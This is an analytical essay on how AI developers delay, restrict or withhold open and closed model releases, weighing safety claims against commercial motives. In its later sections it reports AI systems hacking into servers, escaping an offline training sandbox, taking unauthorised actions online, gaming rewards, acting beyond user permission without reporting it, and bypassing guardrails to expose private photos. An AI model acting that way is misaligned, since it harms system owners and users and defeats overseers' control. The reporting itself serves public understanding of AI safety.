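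Defenders learn to protect themselves partly by working with capable models, but wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore proposes widening access in stages, for example through monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Safety spending can also include protecting the wider ecosystem. If a company spends $5 million helping hospitals find flaws in their software before it publishes a model, that work reduces the harm from the model without changing its weights. Unlike refusal training, this protection remains after someone fine-tunes the model. However, it also protects against other developers' models, so a company acting only in its own interest would spend too little on it.

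The cost of the rule to Thinking Machines is hard to estimate because the company sets no threshold for holding a model back and names no body to decide what the evidence supports. It also wants the stages to move quickly so that what defenders learn stays relevant, which limits how long a delay is likely to last. There is some evidence of spending, since the company paid for a worst-case fine-tuning study and gave outside testers early access to Inkling. Staging need not cost a developer much, because customers can pay for hosted access and hosted fine-tuning, and no other host can undercut the price until the weights are public.

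### EU duties on open models

These rules are voluntary, but the European Union imposes some legal duties on developers of open models. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them. TechCentral.ie reports that Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of this documentation if they pose no systemic risk. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that publishes weights under a licence restricting what people may do with them may not qualify for the exemption.

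The exemption is reasonable because the documents it waives mostly inform other people about a model, and a developer that publishes the weights and describes how the model works has already provided much of that information. The duties that come with systemic risk exist to prevent harm to the public, and being able to download a model doesn't make it less useful for an attack. Tse and colleagues list these duties as evaluating the model, running adversarial tests, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity protections. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. According to its preamble, compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release, which is a reason to take them beforehand.

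The law therefore requires the same minimum of pre-release work on the most capable open models as on closed ones, whether or not a model earns anything. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million over a model it gives away. In the formula for the safety budget, such a fine increases L, the loss that the developer itself would bear. The effect is strongest for large companies with profitable businesses elsewhere and weak for start-ups with little turnover.

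Under the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, a set of guidelines for complying with the law, anyone who changes a model enough to alter its general abilities or systemic risk becomes the "provider" of the new version. This limits the original developer's responsibility for altered copies, which may be the most dangerous ones. Meta has refused to sign the code, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

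### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that the models make it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers, according to CBS News.

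The companies had a recent example from that month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own hardware, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. However, a company could avoid this problem without publishing weights by giving verified defenders access to closed models with weaker filters.

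Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a blog post a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Both claims are hard to test. More people can look for faults in an open model and publish what they find, which can help the developer improve its next model. But the developer cannot repair copies already in circulation, and attackers can read the same findings.

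Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips used to run open-weight models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. Microsoft and Google rent out computing power whichever model their customers choose. Google also publishes the open Gemma models but keeps its most capable ones closed, so it could sign the letter without opening anything that earns it much money.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives limit what it can charge. On 27 July Amodei listed Anthropic's priorities as keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping "industrial-scale distillation", and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Stopping distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, would make it harder for competitors to copy Anthropic's models cheaply. Clubic reports that the Chinese government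 accused Anthropic of raising alarms to push Chinese companies out of the AI race.

Amodei's testing proposal would commit companies to spending money. The cost would probably be small for Anthropic, which already tests its models, and larger for an open developer that does little testing. That difference doesn't make the proposal wrong. Identical tests for both kinds of model would require less of open developers than Tse and colleagues' proposal would, because they want open models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability. The letter's signatories asked policymakers for restraint, but signing it did not oblige any company to do more safety work.

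### Meta's changing position

Meta's position on openness has changed more than once. It began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that he played down the change on an earnings call the same day. He named no dangerous ability or test that would lead Meta to withhold a model's weights, so Meta could have released or withheld any future model without contradicting him.

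In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, later gave safety as one reason, since a company can reduce risks in its own products in ways that it cannot once a model is open. Meta plausibly had a financial reason too. It expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* notes that this spending eventually has to start paying for itself. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, write that Meta could keep the new generation of models proprietary and charge for them.

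Meta partly reversed course in August 2026. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a good personal computer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. The same day, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that safety rests on a balance of power, so distributing powerful AI widely is itself a protection. He rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. By his reasoning, openness could count as a safety measure and reduce the need for others.

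Zuckerberg also announced in the essay that a committee of independent directors would have authority over Meta's safety criteria for releasing models. He wrote that it was not in his interest, Meta's or the world's for him or anyone else to decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. He called on other companies to set up similar bodies.

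This is a stronger commitment than the 2025 remark because it gives people other than the chief executive some power over releases. How strong it is depends on whether the committee acts before or after a release. Sources, a technology newsletter, reports that the committee approves the criteria and audits whether releases comply with them. Reporter.gr describes it as deciding whether new models meet the criteria. The timing matters much more for open models. Meta could withdraw a closed model that failed an audit, but once it has published a model's weights, an audit can improve only the next release.

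Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, argues that the real test will come when a frontier-class model is being considered for release, and that this had not yet happened. Patience also notes that the promise to open "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 lets Meta withhold parts of it.

Two months later, on 12 October, Meta launched a stronger family of models called Muse Wonder but kept the weights private. It sells the models through its API and its coding product, and paying subscribers to its agent app will get access next. According to ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026), they are among the most expensive models on the market, and Meta wants to diversify beyond advertising. Shortly afterwards, Meta published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of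 security and performance.

"Performance" is ambiguous. Wang may have meant that the strongest models run badly on other companies' hardware, or that Meta wants to protect its technical lead. Neither is a safety reason, and his statement does not make clear how much weight performance had or commit Meta to any particular test. For Muse Wonder, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) refers to Meta's Superintelligence Scaling Framework and promises a full report with additional safety evaluations "soon". Customers could therefore use the model before they could read the full safety report. That order is tolerable for a model Meta can still withdraw, but it would be a poor one for published weights, which Meta could not withdraw.

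### When safety and profit favour the same choice

A company that sells its strongest model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, since other hosts could otherwise sell the same model more cheaply. We therefore learn little about its motives when it says it is keeping the model closed for safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company concerned mainly with safety would keep its strongest model closed 90% of the time, and a company concerned mainly with revenue would do so 80% of the time. If we thought the two motives equally likely beforehand, the decision to keep the model closed should shift our odds to only nine to eight in favour of safety.

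The explanation may still be true. Wang is right that Meta can monitor and update a model it hosts, and the risk can be real even if Meta benefits commercially. But choices where safety and profit conflict are better evidence of how much a company would give up for safety.

Releasing a small model's weights creates little commercial conflict for a developer. Patience argues that publishing Muse Glimmer cost Meta almost no revenue, because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising and was unlikely to win much API business with a model of that size. Meta did lose data, since it cannot learn from how people use copies on their own computers. This also affects safety, because the same data could have revealed misuse.

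Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights on 5 August and promised an open version on 10 August. Five days is too short for much new safety work, so either Meta had already done most of the tests it considered necessary for an open release, or it made the promise before finishing them. Patience thinks the speed suggests Meta was responding to some outside event rather than carrying out a planned change of strategy. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to set itself apart from rivals that keep their best models closed.

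By the time Muse Spark Open appeared, Meta had a stronger model to sell. Either caution or profit could lead a developer to release its older model and keep the new one closed, because the older model adds less to what attackers can already do and also earns less.

DeepSeek's rule is somewhat better evidence, because withholding weights would do the company some harm. Openness helped make it popular, and customers that need to keep confidential data on their own machines could move to Alibaba or Moonshot if it closed its best models. But Inc. Russia notes that closing them could also make corporate customers more dependent on DeepSeek's own cloud service, and the policy lets DeepSeek keep selling hosted access to a model whose weights it cannot safely publish. The rule would be most expensive at the middle level, where DeepSeek still wants to publish but must first pay for extra tests.

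Safety budgets also become harder to compare if developers mostly open former flagships. Such a model already has refusal training and has gone through dangerous-capability tests, which the developer paid for when it was selling the model. The open model's own safety budget could then look tiny even though the developer did a good deal of safety work on it. But the developer did that work for a product with filters and monitoring. Opening the model calls for further tests, with the filters off and after hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek has committed to testing with the filters off for models at its middle level. Wang's explanation commits Meta to neither test, although the board committee could require both.

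## Open models that were delayed or withheld for safety

A release rule constrains a developer only when it delays or stops a release, and few such cases are public. Developers often give no date for an open model, so outsiders don't notice delays, and a company can cancel a model without mentioning it. Most known cases involve a model the company had already described or weights it had promised. Two of the cases below, Llama 4 Behemoth and Mistral Large 4, have no stated safety reason and are included for contrast.

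| Model | What the developer had announced | What happened to the weights | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (OpenAI) | Described on 14 February 2019 | Published 5 November 2019, 264 days later | Fear of malicious use |
| Llama 2 34B (Meta) | Described on 18 July 2023 with three other sizes | Only a coding version appeared, on 24 August 2023 | Too little time for red-teaming |
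| gpt-oss (OpenAI), first delay | Release by the end of June 2025 | Postponed on 10 June to later in the summer | A research result |
| gpt-oss, second delay | Release in the week of 14 July 2025 | Postponed on 11 July; published 5 August, 25 days later | Safety tests |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Previewed in April 2025 | Not published with the rest of Llama 4 | Performance, according to press reports |
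| Muse Spark, first version (Meta) | Launched closed on 8 April 2026 | Only a later version appeared | Safety |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Promised on 10 August 2026 | Published 15 October, 66 days later | None for the wait |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Announced in October 2026 | Still unpublished on 17 October | None known |

### GPT-2 and Llama 2 34B

GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it released only a small version and said it was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

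While OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University tested how credible people found its text, and a group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on extremist writing to see what it would produce. By November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay therefore had the kind of value Arrow and Fisher's theory describes, because the company decided with more information than it had in February.

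OpenAI sold no AI products when it delayed the full-size GPT-2, so the delay cost the company little revenue. The delay also gave less protection than its length suggests, because two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the model in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version, but said in the accompanying paper that it was delaying that release because it had lacked time to red-team the model sufficiently. Meta never released the general-purpose 34B model, although five weeks after the Llama 2 launch it released a 34B version of Code Llama, which it had built by training Llama 2 models further on programming.

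Meta withheld a model that fell below its minimum standard for red-teaming, which suggests that it was not indifferent to safety. But it also seems to have had too few people, or to have started them too late, to bring all four models up to that standard. It did red-team the 70-billion-parameter model, the strongest of the four. A bigger budget would have covered them all.

### The two reasons for delaying gpt-oss

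On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 "in the coming months". Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* that he promised to evaluate it, like any other OpenAI model, under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. He also promised "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". Before any delay, then, OpenAI had publicly committed to more pre-release work on this model than on a closed one, for the same reason used in the argument from finality.

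OpenAI first postponed its open-weight model for a reason unrelated to safety. It had planned to release the model by the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June Altman said it would come later in the summer because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time.

OpenAI postponed the launch a second time on Friday 11 July, having planned it for the following week. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reproduces Altman's post, in which he wrote that OpenAI needed time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who led research at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal but wrote that the company's bar for an open release was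 high, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He added that "this one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire it as it does its closed models.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, 36 days after the original target. The research result delayed the release by about two weeks, from the end of June to the week of 14 July. Safety tests then delayed it by another 18 to 22 days. The usual figure of 25 days for the safety delay counts from Altman's announcement, so it includes a few days before the planned release week.

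The two reasons may be connected. If the research result changed the model, OpenAI's tests of the earlier version would no longer have applied to the one it was about to publish, and it would have had to repeat some of them. That would explain why OpenAI was short of time in July for the extra safety work it had promised in March, though neither Altman nor Clark said this was what happened.

OpenAI might also have wanted time to improve gpt-oss so that it would not look weak beside a free Chinese rival. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, in the same week as the second delay, as Particle.news noted in *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The timing is the only evidence for this motive. Safety is probably the main reason for those three weeks, since Altman cited the tests before anyone could know their results, and OpenAI described a worst-case fine-tuning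 study consistent with his explanation when it released the model.

The delays to gpt-oss cost OpenAI little in sales. The Decoder reported that competing cloud providers would also be able to host the model, the first time any OpenAI model had run outside OpenAI's and Microsoft's own services. OpenAI therefore had no exclusive revenue to lose. It launched its new flagship, GPT-5, two days after gpt-oss. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes the open release as a way for OpenAI to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

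OpenAI did lose some reputation. It had to announce two postponements in about a month, the second with no new date, while a competitor was shipping. The announcements also put pressure on OpenAI to publish test results, because Altman had said that the model was waiting for safety tests and releasing it without any published tests would have looked bad.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta's case took longer and is harder to interpret. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) described the model as primarily an in-house tool, "at least for the moment", that ran the assistant in Meta's app and on its website. Meta hoped to open later versions.

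Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) followed on 28 April and concluded that Meta's combined safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. Some of those safeguards operate at the service layer, so the conclusion applies to the hosted product and does not settle whether releasing the weights would be acceptable.

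In May, Wang said that Meta's safety checks had made the model unsuitable for open release. His statement is more credible because it fits the April report. But Meta did not publish results showing what the model could do without its safeguards, or say what would have to change before it could release the weights.

Three months later, Meta pledged to release a version of the model "in the coming weeks", after declining to release the weights earlier in the year, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). The pledge covered version 1.2, a newer model than the one Wang had been talking about.

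Meta may have made the change because it decided that further safety training could make the weights acceptable. Its standards may also have changed, since the April report applied an "Advanced AI Scaling Framework" and Meta now refers to a "Superintelligence Scaling Framework", though the new name may not mean new thresholds. The company also had the commercial and political motives already described.

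Alternatively, the marginal risk may have fallen. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, two weeks before Meta's promise. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Someone looking for an open model to write malicious code already had a better one. The order reversed on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools to use for a task. Muse Spark Open scored 89.2, higher than every rival Meta listed. It may therefore add more for someone automating a long series of steps than for someone writing a single program. Neither test measures misuse, and Meta has not made this argument.

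### Why the open version took 66 days

Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October. Whether it was late is debatable because "the coming weeks" sets no deadline, but most people would expect a wait of less than nine and a half weeks. On 2 September, Meta still planned to publish version 1.2's weights and had just launched version 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

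Meta did not explain the gap. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions additional safety training, which it gave the model because open weights carry their own considerations, and adds that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. That work must have taken some of the time. How much is impossible to say, because a good deal of other work was ready on the same day:

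- Meta had tuned the model to run on a pair of Apple's new Mac Studio computers and had written specialised code to speed it up on Nvidia and AMD chips.
- It had arranged for companies including Together AI and Fireworks AI to host the model, and for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face to offer the download.
- PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for retraining the model, which also had to be ready.
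- Meta had written a new licence. Riley reports that a company with more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement to sell the model as a hosted service.

The licence matters for the revenue argument as well as the timing, because it lets Meta charge the hosting companies most able to take its customers. An open-weight model with terms like these may therefore earn more than one would expect from a free download. The release of retraining tools complicates the safety explanation, because Meta spent part of the period strengthening the model's refusals but published it with software that makes them easier to train away.

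The date also suited Meta. The stronger Muse Wonder had come out three days earlier (The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*), and Meta had kept version 1.2 to itself for 71 days. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, points to rivals instead. Two other Western developers, Reflection and Mistral, had announced scores for their new models, and Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either released theirs.

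The two-month delay probably did little to hurt Meta's standing among American open models. In Meta's own comparison, Riley reports, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, while Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 31.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2. Chinese models were stronger competition, and Meta's model trailed several of them on coding when it was released.

Finishing the full evaluation report would have been a convincing use of the time, but Meta published only a model card with detailed results and promised the report "soon", as it had for Muse Wonder three days before. Meta's post also doesn't mention the committee of independent directors that Zuckerberg announced in August. If the directors had needed several weeks to review the model, that would have been a good reason for the gap, and Meta would have had a strong incentive to say so.

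In mid-September, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had postponed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It is unclear which model he meant. The promise to open version 1.2 was only five weeks old, so "several months" cannot describe that wait. He may have meant the first closed launch, or the decision in spring not to open the weights. He was also arguing that each company can set its own safe pace, and an example of Meta slowing down helped his case.

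### Delays with other causes

Open models are also delayed because they aren't good enough. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the family, in April 2025 while still training it. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had delayed the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta later replaced the Llama family with Muse.

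If Meta had instead said that Behemoth needed more safety tests, outsiders could not have checked, because they had no access to the model. Citing safety makes a company look better than admitting poor performance, so some delays attributed to safety are probably performance delays. This is a reason to doubt the safety explanation for Muse Spark more than the one for gpt-oss. Clark praised gpt-oss's abilities when he announced its delay, and OpenAI released it within a month, when anyone could see that it worked well. Meta never released its first Muse Spark weights.

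Lambert writes that Mistral, a French developer, had announced Mistral Large 4 but had not released the weights by 17 October. There is no known safety reason for the delay. A company may want a few weeks of exclusive sales, or may announce a model early because a competitor is about to announce one. Counting every such gap as safety spending would greatly overstate safety spending on open models.

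### What the length of a delay can tell us

Even when safety is the real reason for a delay, its length measures how far the work overran its schedule, not how much work was done. Suppose one developer assigns ten testers to a model ten weeks before its planned release and publishes on time. Another assigns five testers one week before its planned release, finds that they need four weeks, and publishes three weeks late despite doing less testing.

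| | Early starter | Late starter |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 10 | 5 |
| Weeks of testing | 10 | 4 |
| Tester-weeks of work | 100 | 20 |
| Public delay | None | 3 weeks |

The developer that started late did a fifth of the work and is the only one with a safety delay. A developer that followed Tse and colleagues' advice to begin safety work before training would seldom have a visible delay, unless its tests found something bad.

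OpenAI knew in March that it would publish gpt-oss's weights and that people would modify them. If it discovered in the week before launch that it needed more tests, then either the tests had turned up something unexpected or it had not left enough time. Only the first would be to its credit. The second seems more likely, because Altman said releasing weights was "new for us", and companies often underestimate how long something will take when they plan it for the first time. Either way, OpenAI moved the date once it saw the problem, which Meta had not been willing to do for Llama 2.

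A gap before the weights come out may also be a staged release of the kind Thinking Machines recommends, but a company interested only in revenue would choose a staged release too. Outsiders could tell a safety delay from a commercial one if the developer said beforehand what it was watching for and what would make it cancel the release. None of the developers in the table did this for a particular model, although OpenAI's framework sets general thresholds.

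### Withholding in place of spending

A company that withholds a model may show no safety spending on it, and readers can't tell from its announcement whether it sacrificed anything, because that depends on what the closed model earns. Suppose, with invented figures, that opening a model would bring its developer $20 million in adoption and goodwill, and that making the weights safe enough would cost $8 million. By keeping the model closed, the developer gives up a net $12 million for safety. But if keeping the weights private also brings in $30 million of extra hosted sales, the developer ends up $18 million better off.

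By this reasoning, Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 is somewhat better evidence of caution than its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed in October. Spark at first ran mostly inside Meta's own products, so Meta had few outside sales to protect, while Wonder launched as a paid product at a high price. But even in April, Meta may have wanted to keep its technical lead or prepare to charge later.

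A developer can also withhold a model's weights while releasing some of its abilities. Nolan reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer, the small model it published in August, from the larger closed Muse Spark. Some of Muse Spark's abilities therefore reached the public two months before Muse Spark Open, in a model that runs on a laptop. This may have been a sensible compromise, since a smaller model is usually less dangerous than the one it was trained from.

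Llama 2 34B is the clearest case of a model withheld for lack of safety work, because Meta had so little to gain from withholding it. Meta gave away a larger and stronger model on the same day, so holding back the 34B protected neither revenue nor a technical lead. It inconvenienced people whose computers could run 34 billion parameters but not 70 billion. Unless the model had also turned out disappointing, Meta's stated reason, too little red-teaming, is probably the true one. Budget was also a factor, since Meta chose not to fund the few more weeks of red-teaming that would have finished the job.

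## Closed flagships that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

To blame openness for delays like that of gpt-oss, we would have to show that the same companies release closed models of similar ability on time. That is hard to show for 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each postponed, restricted or cancelled something they meant to sell, usually citing safety or security. Some of these decisions interrupted a model's training rather than its release.

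### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them with nobody guiding it. A model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a stated goal also qualifies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and two earlier posts describe several overlapping interruptions:

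- After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.
- On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules.
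- It held its largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It had not announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was. The finding of 7 August can have delayed Astra by at most 27 days, because the model came out on 3 September.

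That delay is close to the 18 to 22 days that safety tests added to gpt-oss, which stayed below OpenAI's High level, one step under Critical. OpenAI therefore delayed the open model longer relative to the danger, but it launched Astra under restrictions that it could not have placed on gpt-oss.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak access programme, with ChatGPT subscribers and API customers due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems. Semafor describes the early access as a chance for businesses to fix their own vulnerabilities.

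OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor flags a task running through the API, the task stops.

The evidence on whether the extra weeks made Astra safer is mixed. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, a model faces a very hard task and can cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attempt unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers in simulations. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had fixed the behaviour that had just embarrassed it, and AISI tested for a different one.

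### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but withdrew the plan on 28 September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised and for telling the user what it had done. Mint adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

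The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds. An agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will sometimes bypass deliberate restrictions.

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay, but the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. If Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* is right that OpenAI will train the same base model further for later versions, the difference is small, because OpenAI lost the October launch but kept most of the value of its training spending.

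OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on the market but gave up the extra sales that a better model would have brought. The cancellation also came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and the same day that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5.

The faults would also have annoyed customers, because a company that pays an agent to repair its software wants to know what the agent changed. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back that it would not have had for a model it gave away. The decision fits the argument from missing revenue at least as well as it fits unusual caution.

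OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models that month, for a different reason. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to train offline used a flaw in the network settings to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run ended about two and a half hours later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, at most eleven days after the pause began.

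### Anthropic's restrictions and pauses

In early April Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of concerns about the model's hacking ability, according to Gizmodo. It gave a restricted group access to a version called Claude Mythos Preview. In the next generation, selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, while general customers get models such as Claude Fable 5, whose filters block requests to write malware.

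Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during tests, and on 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and shut down its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of that training had restarted, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

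Anthropic had also interrupted work earlier. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. The same month it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

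Few disclosures come this close to measuring safety spending, because a company can roughly estimate the cost of 150 engineers and a spring without new features. Anthropic's reasons were mixed, however. It wanted to stop well-funded attackers from stealing its models, which protects both the public and Anthropic's most valuable property.

In the latest delay, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He may extend it if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for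 latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Other reports describe only the delayed start to training, and Scripps itself notes that Anthropic has continued to release models in recent months.

Amodei spoke of "costly delays" without giving a sum. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so if starting six weeks late eventually cost it 1% of six weeks' revenue at that rate, the loss would be about $38 million. This is only a rough illustration, and the rise in Anthropic's share price is evidence against a loss.

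### Meta's API and its Muse agent

Meta postponed two closed products in 2026, and safety was the stated reason for only one of them. It had planned to sell API access to Muse Spark around the model's April launch. Two days after the launch, Alexandr Wang wrote that the API was "coming soon", but it had not appeared by early June. *Meta keeps delaying the release of its new AI model to developers*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint, attributes the first postponement to bugs and missing infrastructure. Meta told Reuters that it was testing the API with partners and expected to release it that month (*Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says*).

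Meta was already preparing to charge for access to Muse Spark when it decided in April to withhold the model's weights, so the decision looks less like pure caution.

The other product was Muse, a personal assistant that can send emails, book travel and make purchases for its user. Meta launched it on 8 September. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, almost certainly referring to this assistant. Paul reported for Reuters that Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, confirmed the delay and said the company had held the product back in April to make it more secure.

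The delay lasted more than four months and cost Meta revenue from subscriptions, which it now sells at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes one result of the work, a separate agent that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. But The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* reports that Meta's minimum requirements covered privacy and performance as well as safety, so only part of the delay counts as safety spending. In the week of the launch, Meta employees still reported serious flaws, including a case where the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private photos.

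Muse runs on Muse Spark, which began answering questions in Meta's chatbot in April, months before Meta would let it act on people's accounts. Meta's caution depended on what the model could do in a particular product.

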